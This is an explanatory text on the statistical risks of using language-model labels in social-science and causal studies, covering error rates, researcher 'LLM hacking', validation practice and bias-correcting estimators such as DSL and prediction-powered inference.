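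The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets of tweets, news articles, party manifestos, survey answers and other texts, all with human labels. Eighteen models labelled the texts: four versions of Meta's Llama 3, nine of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, three of Google's Gemma 3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With five to seven prompts per task, the models produced 13 million labels.

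The 2,361 hypotheses each compare two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. Few of these comparisons concern a causal effect, but the arithmetic is the same as in a trial with a labelled outcome. Baumann and colleagues ran each regression with the human labels and again with the model's labels, and sorted the discrepancies into four types:

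| Error | Result with human labels | Result with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Type II | Significant difference | No significant difference |
| Type S (sign) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction |
| Type M (magnitude) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the same direction, but of another size |

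The rates for four of the models, and for labels drawn at random, were:

| Labels from | Type I | Type II | Type S | Overall risk | Average error in size (Type M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% | 77.1% |
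| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% | – |

The overall risk, the figure people usually quote, is about 31% for the strongest models and 50% for the smallest. It is the share of conclusions that would be wrong if half of the tested differences existed. Baumann and colleagues calculate it by adding the first three rates and dividing by two, because a Type I error can occur only where the human labels show no difference, and the other two errors only where they show one. With any other proportion of real differences, the share for GPT-4o would be between 26% and 36%.

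The mix of true and false hypotheses matters more for the findings a field publishes. If only 10 of every 100 hypotheses were true, then at GPT-4o's error rates the 90 false ones would give about 24 significant results and the 10 true ones about 6 with the right sign, so about four in five significant findings would be wrong. With a Type I error rate of 5% and the same 6 correct discoveries, about two in five would be wrong.

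Larger models improve mostly by missing fewer real differences. The Type I rate is nearly the same for the smallest Llama and GPT-4o. Random labels have a much lower Type I rate, since errors unrelated to the groups cannot create a difference between them. The models' false positives must therefore come largely from differential error, or from real differences that the test with human labels was too weak to detect.

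Even when a model detected an effect correctly, it seldom estimated its size accurately. For GPT-4o, only 2.7% of the correctly detected effects were within 10% of the size found with human labels.

### Accidental and deliberate errors

The rates above apply to a well-meaning researcher who picks one reasonable combination of model and prompt at random. Baumann and colleagues call this accidental LLM hacking. They measured deliberate LLM hacking by checking whether at least one of the combinations they tried gives a particular wrong answer, since a dishonest researcher could search for it and report only that one.

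A researcher could almost always find a combination of model and prompt that led to a wrong conclusion. Some combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed none, hid a real difference in 98.1% of cases, and reversed the sign in 68.3%. These rates depend on how many combinations the researcher can try. Eighteen models with at least five prompts each give about 90 tries per hypothesis, and if each try had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail 99% of the time. With only the seven strongest models, the researcher could still create a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%. A combination that gave the right answer also nearly always existed, so readers who see only one set of results cannot tell whether the researcher searched for a combination that produced them.

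### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues then tried to predict which of their 1.4 million regressions would give a wrong conclusion. Their predictors explained only 15% of the variation. Of the explained variation, 56.6% came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, which fits the finding that models miss real differences more often than they produce false ones. The task accounted for 20.8%, the distance of the p-value from 0.05 for 10.2%, and the model's F1 score for 7.7%.

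Two features of the prompt, whether it contained worked examples and how detailed it was, together explained about 0.1%. Changing the wording still often changes the conclusion, but these two features do not predict when. The analysis holds the F1 score constant, so it leaves out any effect wording has through that score. The best and worst prompts for the same model and task typically differed by more than 10 F1 points.

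A p-value near 0.05 is the more useful warning, because researchers can calculate the p-value from their own labelled data. Error rates peaked near this threshold but remained substantial even for very small p-values.

Accuracy is a weaker guide to the risk. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% but an overall risk of 50%. The risk was also unrelated to how well human annotators agreed. It varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o's risk was 2% for recognising humour and 47% for recognising fake news.

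### How far the benchmark affects these rates

All these rates treat the result with human labels as correct, but human labels contain errors. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. That probably made the tasks easier for the models, so the error rates on complete collections may be higher. But many of the datasets have only one label per text, so disagreement could not be detected in them. On two politeness tasks, the annotators' agreement was only 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that labeled those texts more accurately than the annotators did would be counted as making errors.

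The significance criterion also makes the study count a Type I error when the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, even though the two estimates may be almost identical and the effect may be real. The Type I rate reached nearly 70% for hypotheses whose p-value with human labels was just above 0.05, and some of the errors counted there are probably correct detections.

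Baumann and colleagues tested whether the two estimates differed significantly. Where the conclusions conflicted, the estimates differed significantly in 58% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, so chance could explain the gap in more than a third of the supposed errors. Where the conclusions agreed, the estimates still differed significantly in 21% to 28% of cases. Over all hypotheses, the share was 35% to 42%. Counting errors by whether the estimates differ significantly would therefore classify many individual cases differently but would not make the models look better overall.

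The second check replaced the verdicts "difference" and "no difference" with the estimated probability that each difference exists in the wider population. GPT-4o's Type I rate then rose from 19.7% to 31.3%, while the Type II and Type S rates fell and the overall risk hardly changed. The starting rate of 19.7% is lower than the figure in the table, presumably because this check averages differently.

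About half of the hypotheses compare texts that contain a certain keyword with texts that don't. The model reads the keyword, so the keyword can influence the label directly, as the party names did in the Austrian experiment. Researchers who compare groups defined by outside records, such as a list of who received coaching, may see fewer such errors.

The models are also a limitation. All eighteen date from 2024 or 2025, and they could write at most 20 tokens per answer, so they had no room to reason before choosing a label. The current models are far stronger. The risk for Llama fell by about 14 points between the versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters but only by 5 between 8 and 70 billion, which suggests that size alone would not have removed it. This says little about models that improved in other ways. The 31% is best read as a measurement of the models of that period, used without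 any human correction. (The study's test of corrections belongs to the next section.)

### Bills, headlines and speeches

Ludwig and colleagues looked at individual regressions of the kind economists run. They took headlines from 2019 about some 6,000 listed companies and had five OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full and mini versions of GPT-4o, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5) label each one as good, bad or neutral news for the company. Each model received nine prompts. Two basic prompts differed only in the format of the answer, and the others added a role such as "expert in finance" or a request to think carefully. The researchers then estimated how share price movements over the next one, five and ten days varied with the label.

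The estimates varied markedly across the 45 combinations of model and prompt, even in the direction of the relationship. A reviewer would not object to any of the prompts. The label is the explanatory variable here, so its errors act like errors in a labelled treatment.

In their other test, Ludwig and colleagues used the label as the outcome. Four of the same models (all except GPT-4o mini) assigned 10,000 randomly chosen bills from the US Congress to policy areas such as health or defence. The researchers then estimated how a bill's topic depended on its sponsor's party and ideology and on the chamber where the bill started. Again, the estimates changed with the model and the prompt, sometimes in sign. Trained annotators had already labelled these bills, and measured against that benchmark, most of the uncorrected estimates were substantially biased.

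Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, a methods lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research, extended the comparison beyond OpenAI's models. They used models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to label the tone of speeches about immigration in the US Congress between 1880 and 2020 as favourable, neutral or hostile. The estimated gap in tone between the parties varied in size and significance across models and prompts. Dell and Rambachan do not report a change of sign, unlike for the bills. The human labels came from an earlier study of the same speeches that used a detailed coding guide, so defining the concept carefully is not enough to make the results consistent across models and prompts.

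### Models with equal scores make different mistakes

Models that score about equally well on public tests can still disagree on many individual questions, so choosing among them may not avoid the problem. Yang and Wang compared many models' answers to two multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, and GPQA, with 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Pairs of models with comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and between 17% and 65% of the GPQA questions. For the strongest models, which answered more than 60% of questions correctly, the ranges were 16% to 38% and 17% to 32%. The prompts were fixed and the settings excluded random variation, so the differences come from the models.

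The figures also show that the strongest models share mistakes. If two models each got 70% of the questions right and erred independently, exactly one would be right on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the questions, so they would disagree on at least that share. A later section discusses these shared errors.

Disagreement on exam questions does not necessarily bias an effect estimate, so Yang and Wang added the antibiotic simulation described earlier, in which two labellers of almost equal accuracy erred in opposite directions. In the simulation, the drug multiplies the odds of an adverse event by 2.7, but a researcher would report 1.4 with one labeller and 4.2 with the other. Comparing the labellers' accuracy would give the researcher little basis for choosing between them.

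The reanalysis of the reading programme with eight models also covered the pupils' science essays, on which the estimates ranged from 0.11 standard deviations with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B. The sign stayed the same in this trial but changed in the reanalysis of Russian television news, where Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gave opposite answers and disagreed on half of the news items. Besides mentions of Russian officials, the original study covered Vladimir Putin, foreign economies and foreign governments, and the estimates for these also varied widely between models.

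The essay trial's conclusion held when the model changed, but the news study's did not. This may be because the essay trial estimates a fairly large effect on a score that follows a detailed rubric, while the news study depends on a subtler judgement, whether an item credits or blames an official. Two studies are too few to establish a rule.

### What published studies check

Readers of a published study can judge these risks only if the researchers tested their labels and reported how they made them. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in leading journals in political science, psychology and related fields between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 that used a prompted language model to measure a social concept, with 50 separate measurement tasks in total. The model labelled data in 47 of these tasks and simulated survey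 respondents in the other three.

The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, five of which supplied data for the main analysis. One paper used a model to label headlines for four concepts but checked only the labels for the most important one.

Comparison with some reference label was the usual check, for 39 of the 50 tasks. The reference was often weak:

- For 16 tasks, the comparison involved the output of another program, such as a word-counting tool. Researchers who used a ready-made tool mostly had not checked whether it worked for their concept.
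- Some papers compared very few texts, in one case 50 out of 68,000 posts. If a category covers 4% of the posts, a sample of 50 contains about two of them.
- Papers mostly reported the percentage of agreement or a correlation, which can look high simply because one answer is very common.

Desai and colleagues recommend validating labels in more than one way, for example by checking whether they relate to other variables as theory predicts. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind. In a causal study, however, the researcher may be testing that theory, and labels that reproduce the expected effect may reflect a bias in the model toward that effect.

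The papers also left much of the measurement undescribed. For 29 tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, for example by asking only whether a post is offensive. Only four papers explained how they turned the model's written answers into categories. Some models refuse to answer questions about sensitive texts. One team dropped the texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the question until it got a number. If one group's texts trigger more refusals, dropping them changes the comparison between the groups.

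The 27 papers are all the search found in those journals, so they show practice in the leading journals of a few fields. Methods papers are not much stricter about validation. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested or gave advice on labelling with language models. Of the 85 that recommended such labelling, at least under some conditions, 48 did not address validation.

### What ensembles can fix

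The easiest response is to run many combinations of model and prompt instead of one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* proposes a protocol that sets the number of models, prompts, and repeated answers to each prompt. The researcher combines the answers into one label by a rule fixed in advance. Repeated answers even out a model's random variation, different prompts even out the effects of wording, and different models even out their individual biases. Errors shared by all the models and prompts remain.

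Recall the model that missed more successes among coached smokers and so turned a true effect of 10 points into an estimate of 4. Suppose that three such models label every report, and the majority decides:

| How the three models err | Sensitivity, coached | Sensitivity, others | False-positive rate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same reports | 75% | 90% | 5% | +4.0 points |
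| Independently of one another | 84% | 97% | 0.7% | +5.8 points |

With many independent models, the estimate would approach 10. Dell and Rambachan find that real models' errors are strongly correlated, so real models fall between the two rows. Voting can also reduce accuracy on reports that most models misread. If three independent models each recognise only 40% of the successes in one kind of report, the majority recognises 35%.

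A researcher can also report the whole range of estimates instead of combining them, as Baumann and colleagues suggest. A wide range is a clear warning that the conclusion depends on the choice of model and prompt. A narrow range is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the models can all err in the same direction, and the range is not a confidence interval. In the essay trial, all eight models gave smaller estimates for social studies than the human scores did, so no average of the eight can reach the human estimate. Counting the estimates does not help when they disagree on the sign. Ludwig and colleagues ask what we would have learned if 60% of the combinations of model and prompt gave one sign and 40% gave the other.

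Better prompting software may narrow the range of results. Dell and Rambachan mention a 2026 tool whose labels vary less between prompts that mean the same thing. Less variation would make results easier to reproduce, though the labels can still be consistently wrong.

### What preregistration can fix

Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they see the results. Baumann and colleagues recommend listing the models, prompts and settings in the plan and reporting the results of every planned combination. This addresses deliberate error. Where the human labels showed no difference, a researcher who tried all the study's combinations could find a false difference 94.4% of the time. The rate was 26.3% for a researcher who committed in advance to GPT-4o and one randomly chosen prompt. This is still about five times the 5% that a significance test is designed to allow, because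 a plan does not change the model's errors.

A plan is also hard to enforce when the texts and the models already exist. Labelling a collection takes hours and costs little, so a researcher can try fifty combinations of model and prompt in private and then register the one that worked. Committing to the first suitable model released after registration prevents this, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But the researcher has then tuned the prompt on older models and cannot know how well the new one will follow it. A validation sample drawn after the new model has labelled the texts would show how well it did.

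## How far can a small set of human labels correct the estimate?

Researchers can use a validation sample both to measure a model's labelling errors and to correct the estimate. The model labels every text, and people carefully read and label a random subset. The researchers then calculate the model's average error in that subset and subtract it from the result for the whole collection.

Suppose the smoking study has 50,000 reports from coached people and 50,000 from the others. The true quit rates are 0.30 and 0.20. Because of the differential errors described earlier, the model labels 0.26 of the coached group's reports and 0.276 of the other group's as "stopped", so coaching appears slightly harmful. The team draws 500 reports at random from each group and reads them:

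| | Coached | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the model labels "stopped", all reports | 0.260 | 0.276 | −0.016 |
| Average gap between human and model labels, 500 reports | +0.040 | −0.076 | +0.116 |
| Corrected share | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |

The gap is the human label minus the model's, where 1 means "stopped" and 0 means "still smoking". The table shows the gaps that samples of 500 would give on average. The gaps in any one sample will differ a little from these averages, which makes the corrected estimate uncertain.

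The team has to measure the gap separately in each group. If it pooled all 1,000 readings, it would find an average gap of −0.018, and adding that to both shares would leave the estimated effect at −0.016.

### The correction for each text

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* turns this idea into a procedure called design-based supervised learning (DSL). For each text i, the team calculates a corrected outcome:

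$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat g_i)$$

Here ĝ is the machine's value for the text and Y is the human label. R is 1 if a person has read the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text enters the validation sample. For an unread text, the corrected outcome is ĝ.

In the smoking study, π is 500/50,000 = 0.01. If a person reads a report and agrees with the model, the outcome doesn't change. If the model missed a success, the corrected outcome is 0 + 100 × 1 = 100, and if it recorded a false one, the corrected outcome is 1 − 100 = −99. These values make no sense as outcomes for one smoker, but each report that a person reads stands for 100 reports. On average, the 500 coached reports that people read contain 37.5 missed successes and 17.5 false ones, a net of 20 missed successes. The correction therefore adds 20 × 100 = 2,000 to the 13,000 successes the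 model recorded, which gives a success rate of 15,000/50,000 = 0.30.

The team can then use the corrected outcomes in a regression or, if there are confounders, in the inverse propensity weighting formula.

The value ĝ can be the model's label, but DSL usually improves on it by training a second program on the human-labelled texts to predict the true value from the model's label and other information, such as the group. If that program has trained on the text whose value it predicts, the gap for that text will look too small. The team therefore uses cross-fitting, which means splitting the texts into, say, five parts and predicting the values in each part with a program trained on the other four.

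Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a shorter formula in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. With N texts in total, n of them in the validation sample V, and f for the model's value, it estimates an average as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in V}(Y_i-f_i)$$

This is the calculation in the table above. *Measurement with Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) shows that it equals the average of the DSL values when every text has the same probability n/N of entering the sample. The paper also rearranges it into the average human label, plus the model's average label over all texts, minus the model's average label over the sample. In this form, the model's labels correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set of texts. If the model labels 28% of the sampled reports "stopped" but only 26% of all reports, the sample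 probably contains slightly too many successes, so the formula lowers the human estimate by 2 percentage points.

### Why the model's errors cancel out

Consider a single text with true value Y. With probability π a person reads it, and the corrected outcome is ĝ + (Y − ĝ)/π. Otherwise it is ĝ. The average over the two possibilities is

$$\pi\left[\hat g+\frac{Y-\hat g}{\pi}\right]+(1-\pi)\,\hat g=\hat g+(Y-\hat g)=Y$$

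The model's prediction cancels out, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is biased, makes different errors in the two groups or has memorized the result of a published trial. The model's quality affects only how much the corrected outcomes vary, and thus how precise the estimate is.

Dell and Rambachan explain this by treating human labels as data that are missing for the texts the team didn't read. Reading a text is then like receiving a treatment in a causal study, and the probability of reading it is like the propensity score. A doubly robust estimator combines outcome imputation with inverse propensity weighting and gives the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. In the DSL formula, ĝ is the imputation, and the second term divides its errors by the probability of reading the text. When patients choose their own drugs, researchers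 have to estimate the propensity scores, so both the predictions and the probabilities can be wrong. Here the team chose the sampling probabilities, so those are always correct.

### What the model's labels are worth

In the smoking study, the standard error (the typical chance deviation of the estimate) is about 0.027 for the human labels alone and 0.021 for the corrected effect. The correction narrows the 95% interval from about 0.05–0.15 to 0.06–0.14. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take about 840 readings per group instead of 500, so the model's labels on the other 49,500 reports improve precision about as much as 340 more human readings per group would.

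The team can do better by giving the model's contribution a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_V + \lambda\,(\bar f_{all}-\bar f_V)$$

The first term is the average human label in the sample, and the bracket is the model's average over all texts minus its average over the sample. The bracket is zero on average, so every fixed λ gives a valid estimate. The original form of prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels, which is about 0.76 for the coached group and 0.62 for the others. These weights lower the standard error to 0.019, about what 1,020 human labels per group would give without the model.

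The weight λ matters more when the outcome is rare. Suppose 5% of a group stopped smoking, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.08, so most of its "stopped" labels are wrong. Compared with using the human labels alone, setting λ = 1 would make the standard error of this group's quit rate about 36% larger, while the best weight, about 0.3, would make it 10% smaller.

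Dell and Rambachan give a formula for the number of human labels that the combined data are worth, where ρ is the correlation between the true values and the machine's:

$$n_{eff}=\frac{n\,N}{n+(N-n)(1-\rho^2)}$$

For the coached group, the correlation ρ is 0.73, so 500 human labels are worth about 1,060. With an unlimited number of reports, they would be worth about 1,075. Collecting more reports would barely help, but a better model would help a lot. With a correlation of 0.9, the 500 labels would be worth about 2,500, and with 0.5 only about 660.

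### Tests against complete human labels

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* tested DSL on collections that people had labelled completely, so the true values were known. One test used 10,000 bills from the US Congress to estimate how the chance that a bill concerned the economy varied with its sponsor's party, ideology and chamber. Only DSL and estimates from human labels alone had 95% intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. DSL's typical error was 14% smaller than that of human labels alone when GPT-3's prompt contained no examples, and 31% smaller when it contained five.

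The other tests estimated the share of texts in each category for 17 tasks, using an older open model, Flan-UL2, and 100 human labels per task. Most of the collections had about 500 texts. Three of the tasks show the range of results, with typical errors in percentage points and, in brackets, how often the 95% interval contained the true share:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model labels uncorrected | Human labels alone | DSL |
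|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 (0.6%) | 5.0 (94.8%) | 4.3 (96.2%) |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 (67.2%) | 3.7 (94.2%) | 3.2 (94.0%) |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 (0.0%) | 5.0 (94.8%) | 4.9 (94.8%) |

In the emotion task, the uncorrected labels came closer to the truth on average than DSL did. But their intervals missed the true share a third of the time, and a researcher who had only the model's labels could not have distinguished this task from the other two, where those labels had large biases. DSL removed those biases but improved little on the human labels alone when the model was poor.

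### When the text supplies the treatment

A team cannot put corrected values into the treatment column, because a regression squares that column and squaring a corrected value does not give a valid estimate of the true value's square. The solution is to correct each total that the analysis uses, such as the sum of the squared treatment values.

In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 smokers had received coaching. The model flagged 970 people as coached, of whom 264 had stopped smoking. If a validation sample, scaled up to all 10,000, shows that these counts are too low by 30 and 36, respectively, the corrected quit rate for the coached is (264 + 36)/(970 + 30) = 30%. Subtracting the same corrections from the counts for the uncoached gives 1,800/9,000 = 20%.

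Unlike a correction from error rates, this one works even if the model tends to miss the coached people who did best. It is less precise, however, because a sample of 500 contains only about 15 coached people the model missed. The standard error of the coached group's quit rate would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 6.5 if we used only the roughly 50 coached people in the sample.

Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling*, handle errors in the treatment and the outcome together. In two-phase sampling, researchers first collect cheap records for every patient and then careful ones for a subset, which they may choose using the cheap records. One of their two estimators calculates what each patient in the subset would contribute to the ordinary doubly robust effect estimate. For the other patients, it predicts that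 contribution from the cheap records and corrects the predictions as before.

The estimators were tested on data from 1,310 HIV patients at a clinic in Tennessee. The question was whether starting treatment within a month of the first visit lowered the risk of an AIDS-defining illness over three years. The electronic records were wrong about early treatment for 4.1% of patients and about the illness for 12.5%. In the unchecked records, early treatment appeared to raise the risk by 3.9 percentage points. After researchers checked the records for every patient, the estimate was a reduction of 1.1 points, which agrees with trial findings.

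Barnatchez and colleagues then pretended that researchers had checked only 10% to 50% of the patients. They were more likely to sample patients with a recorded illness or early treatment, and accounted for this in the weights. The corrected estimates were somewhat biased in the smallest samples but approached the right value as the samples grew. The errors came from hospital records rather than a language model, but the argument does not depend on their source.

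With several treatments, the gain in precision is smaller. *Causal Inference with Multiple Misclassified Exposures* (Murali, Barnatchez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how two kinds of bacteria affect lung function in 651 cystic fibrosis patients. Throat swabs detect the bacteria less reliably than sputum samples. For one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the estimated loss of lung function was 1.68 points using swabs and 7.88 using sputum samples. A swab helps to estimate the joint effects only if it is right about both bacteria. If it were right 80% of the time for each, independently, it would be right about both only 64% of the time.

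Some variables are averages over many texts, such as the monthly share of newspaper articles that mention uncertainty about economic policy. Correcting each month's share removes the bias but leaves random error, which shrinks the estimated effect if the share is an explanatory variable in a later regression. Dell and Rambachan calculate the size of this error and use it in a standard formula to undo the shrinkage.

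### Several models, and a better choice of texts

Duan and Pelger (2026), in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, combine the labels of several models in a method they call AI-Powered Inference. For each total or average S that the analysis needs, they start from the human labels and add one adjustment for each combination of model and prompt, m:

$$\hat S=\hat S_{human}+\sum_m \lambda_m\left(\hat S_m^{all}-\hat S_m^{read}\right)$$

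The bracket compares model m's result on all texts with its result on the texts that people read, weighted by their sampling probabilities. The bracket is again zero on average, so the weights given to the models affect only precision. If all the models are poor, these weights shrink towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

In simulations with 5,000 records and human labels for 5% of them, uncorrected model labels gave 95% intervals that almost never contained the true value. Correction that weighted three models equally gave intervals about three to four times as wide as those from human labels alone. With estimated weights and a better choice of texts, the intervals were about 30% narrower in two of the three simulated settings and contained the true value about 95% of the time.

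It is better to read the texts on which the models are most likely to be wrong. These texts aren't known in advance, so Duan and Pelger use disagreement between the models as a guide. They first read a small random sample, the pilot, to learn how disagreement relates to error. They then use that relationship to set each remaining text's probability of being read, which they always keep above zero. Texts on which all the models make the same mistake will get a low probability, which reduces precision but causes no bias. A small pilot can still make the intervals unreliable. In the third simulated setting, where the models made large errors on a few unusual records, the intervals contained the true value only 87.6% of the time after a pilot of 125 records.

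Duan and Pelger also applied the method to 259,970 headlines, asking whether good news about a company predicts its share return in the following month. Twelve combinations of model and prompt gave coefficients from 0.083 to 0.226. Human labels alone, covering about 5% of the data, gave 0.561, with an interval from −0.027 to 1.149. AI-Powered Inference gave 0.312, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.614. All twelve uncorrected estimates lie inside this corrected interval, so the data do not establish Duan and Pelger's conclusion that uncorrected labels understate the relationship by about 40%. The evidence for the method in this application is that its interval is about half as wide as the one from human labels alone.

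Adding more models can make the estimate less precise, because the weights on their labels have to be estimated from the small human sample. With dozens of combinations of model and prompt, the errors in those weights can be larger than the gain from the extra labels. In *Surrogate-Powered Inference*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore shrink most of the weights to zero, so that adding model labels should not make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

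### Predictions in randomised trials

The same mathematics can make a randomised trial more precise when the outcomes are measured reliably and no text needs labelling. A language model predicts each participant's outcome with and without the treatment from information recorded before the trial. With h for the prediction and e for the known probability of treatment, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(X_i,1)-h(X_i,0)+\frac{T_i\,(Y_i-h(X_i,1))}{e}-\frac{(1-T_i)(Y_i-h(X_i,0))}{1-e}\right]$$

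The predictions cancel out when averaged over the random assignment of treatment, as ĝ does in DSL when averaged over the random choice of which texts to read. In a trial with two equal groups, predictions that correlate at 0.4 with the outcomes reduce the variance of the estimated effect by about 16% compared with a simple difference in averages, which is equivalent to having about 19% more participants.

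De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, average several such estimates, one for each language model and one that uses only the trial's own data, and choose the weights to minimise the variance. They drew small samples from completed survey experiments and used predictions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. The variance fell by 5% to 30% in the smallest samples. In larger samples, the gain over ordinary adjustment was only 2% to 3%, because a regression with enough participants can learn most of what the models contributed. In the best case, an experiment with 75 participants reached the same precision with 20% fewer people.

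Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, show that outcomes from the trial itself, as well as from the model's training data, can leak into the predictions. They simulated trials based on a study of smartphone apps for depression and gave GPT-4o-mini a few participants' results as examples in its prompt. When they used its predictions as ordinary covariates, the estimated effect was biased, and the bias grew with the number of examples.

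Their own method, CALM, takes the examples from a separate part of the data and averages the predictions over 200 random sets of examples. It subtracts the average prediction for similar participants and weights the remainder by how well that remainder tracks real outcomes in each kind of participant. The intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. The estimates were more precise than with ordinary adjustment, even when the prompt contained only the participants' recorded characteristics and no free text.

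### Do corrected estimates miss too many real effects?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels in their study of 2,361 hypotheses. The techniques differed in which texts people labeled, how the human and model labels were combined, and which model was used. The correction methods were DSL and confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people label more of the texts that the model is expected to get wrong.

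Replacing the model's labels with human ones where these existed still left the false positive rate between 30% and 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it substantially. But both methods missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected combination of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points.

Baumann and colleagues call this an inherent statistical trade-off rather than a failure of the methods, and the smoking study illustrates why. The uncorrected model labels have a standard error of only 0.003, so nearly any difference is statistically significant, including differences that the model's errors create. The corrected standard error is larger, at 0.021, because it includes the uncertainty about those errors. The uncorrected analysis misses few real effects, but this doesn't make it more reliable,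 because it also reports false ones.

Human labels alone often did best. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any technique that used a language model. Adjusting the significance threshold to equalise false positives did not change this ranking. In theory, a correction with the best weights should be at least as precise as the human labels alone, but this holds only in large samples. Confidence-driven inference, which includes such a weight, still did worse than the human labels alone.

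The size of the collections may be part of the explanation. Baumann and colleagues included a task if the human sample made up at most 70% of its texts. At that limit, 1,000 human labels leave only about 430 texts for the model to label. With a correlation of 0.7, Dell and Rambachan's formula gives an effective sample of about 1,170, and the error in estimating the weights could easily cancel out that gain. The smoking study, by contrast, has 100 reports for every human label. With standard errors like those above, the team would miss a true effect of 5 points 55% of the time using human labels alone, 34% with the simple correction and 25% with the best weights.

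A team with 2,000 texts should therefore probably read as many as it can, whereas a team with 100,000 has more to gain from a correction. Baumann and colleagues also found that labels from strong models can reduce the overall risk when there are very few human labels. They suggest the uncorrected combination when missed effects are the main worry, as in replication studies. That seems like bad advice for a study that tests whether an effect is real, because the false-positive rate is above 30%.

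### If nobody knows the sampling probabilities

The cancellation requires that every text has some chance of entering the sample and that the team knows that chance. Suppose the team checks only reports that the model labelled "stopped". It can remove the false successes, but it never sees the successes the model missed. The two shares fall to 0.225 and 0.18, so the corrected effect is 4.5 points instead of 10, no matter how many reports the team checks.

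Keyword searches have the same defect. Researchers often label only texts that contain certain words, especially when the category they want is rare, so the other texts have no chance of selection. Dell and Rambachan point out that a model's errors probably vary with the words in the text, so its errors on texts with the keyword are a poor guide to its errors on the others. Some of Baumann and colleagues' 21 techniques select only the texts on which the model was least confident. This also leaves the other texts with no chance of selection, and DSL's guarantee does not cover it. Researchers can give rare or difficult texts a higher probability of selection, as long as the others keep a positive one and each labeled text's error is divided by that text's probability.

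Selection can also be accidental. Suppose the readers skip confusing reports and are therefore half as likely to check a report that the model got wrong. The measured gaps shrink to about +0.021 and −0.040, and the corrected effect is 4.6 points. Every human label is correct and the sample looks large, so the team would see no sign of the problem in the result.

If the team estimates the probabilities afterwards, it must have recorded everything that influenced which texts people read. The predictions and the estimated probabilities must also both be reasonably accurate. Murali and colleagues face a similar problem because doctors decided which patients gave sputum samples. They assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics would show the same effects whichever test they had.

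A random sample can also become outdated. If new reports arrive after the team draws it, or the model's provider changes the model before the team has labelled the rest, the measured gap applies to the old collection or the old model, and the team needs to read a new sample.

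## What can be said when trustworthy human labels are missing?

The correction in the previous section needs careful readers to label a random sample of the same reports. Such a sample may be unavailable because experts disagree about what the variable means, the available readers make many mistakes, or the only reliable labels come from another place or an earlier year. The team then has to rely on assumptions about how the labellers err.

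### What counts as the true value

So far, the true value has meant what the best available procedure would record, usually careful expert reading. Dell and Rambachan discuss the objection that much of what experts contribute is a detailed rubric that settles the awkward cases, and that once it exists, it isn't obvious that a trained person applies it better than a strong language model does.

Some researchers might therefore define the variable as the model's output. This removes labelling errors by definition, but different models then measure different variables. In the smoking study, a model with equal error rates in both groups gave an effect of 8.5 percentage points, and a model with differential errors gave −1.6. Under this definition, both estimates are correct, each for its own variable. The effect would also have to be estimated again with every new generation of models.

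Another view is that human and model labels are all imperfect measurements of a true value that nobody observes. This view suits a variable like a speech's hostility to immigrants, which no test can measure, better than one like recent smoking, which a breath test can detect.

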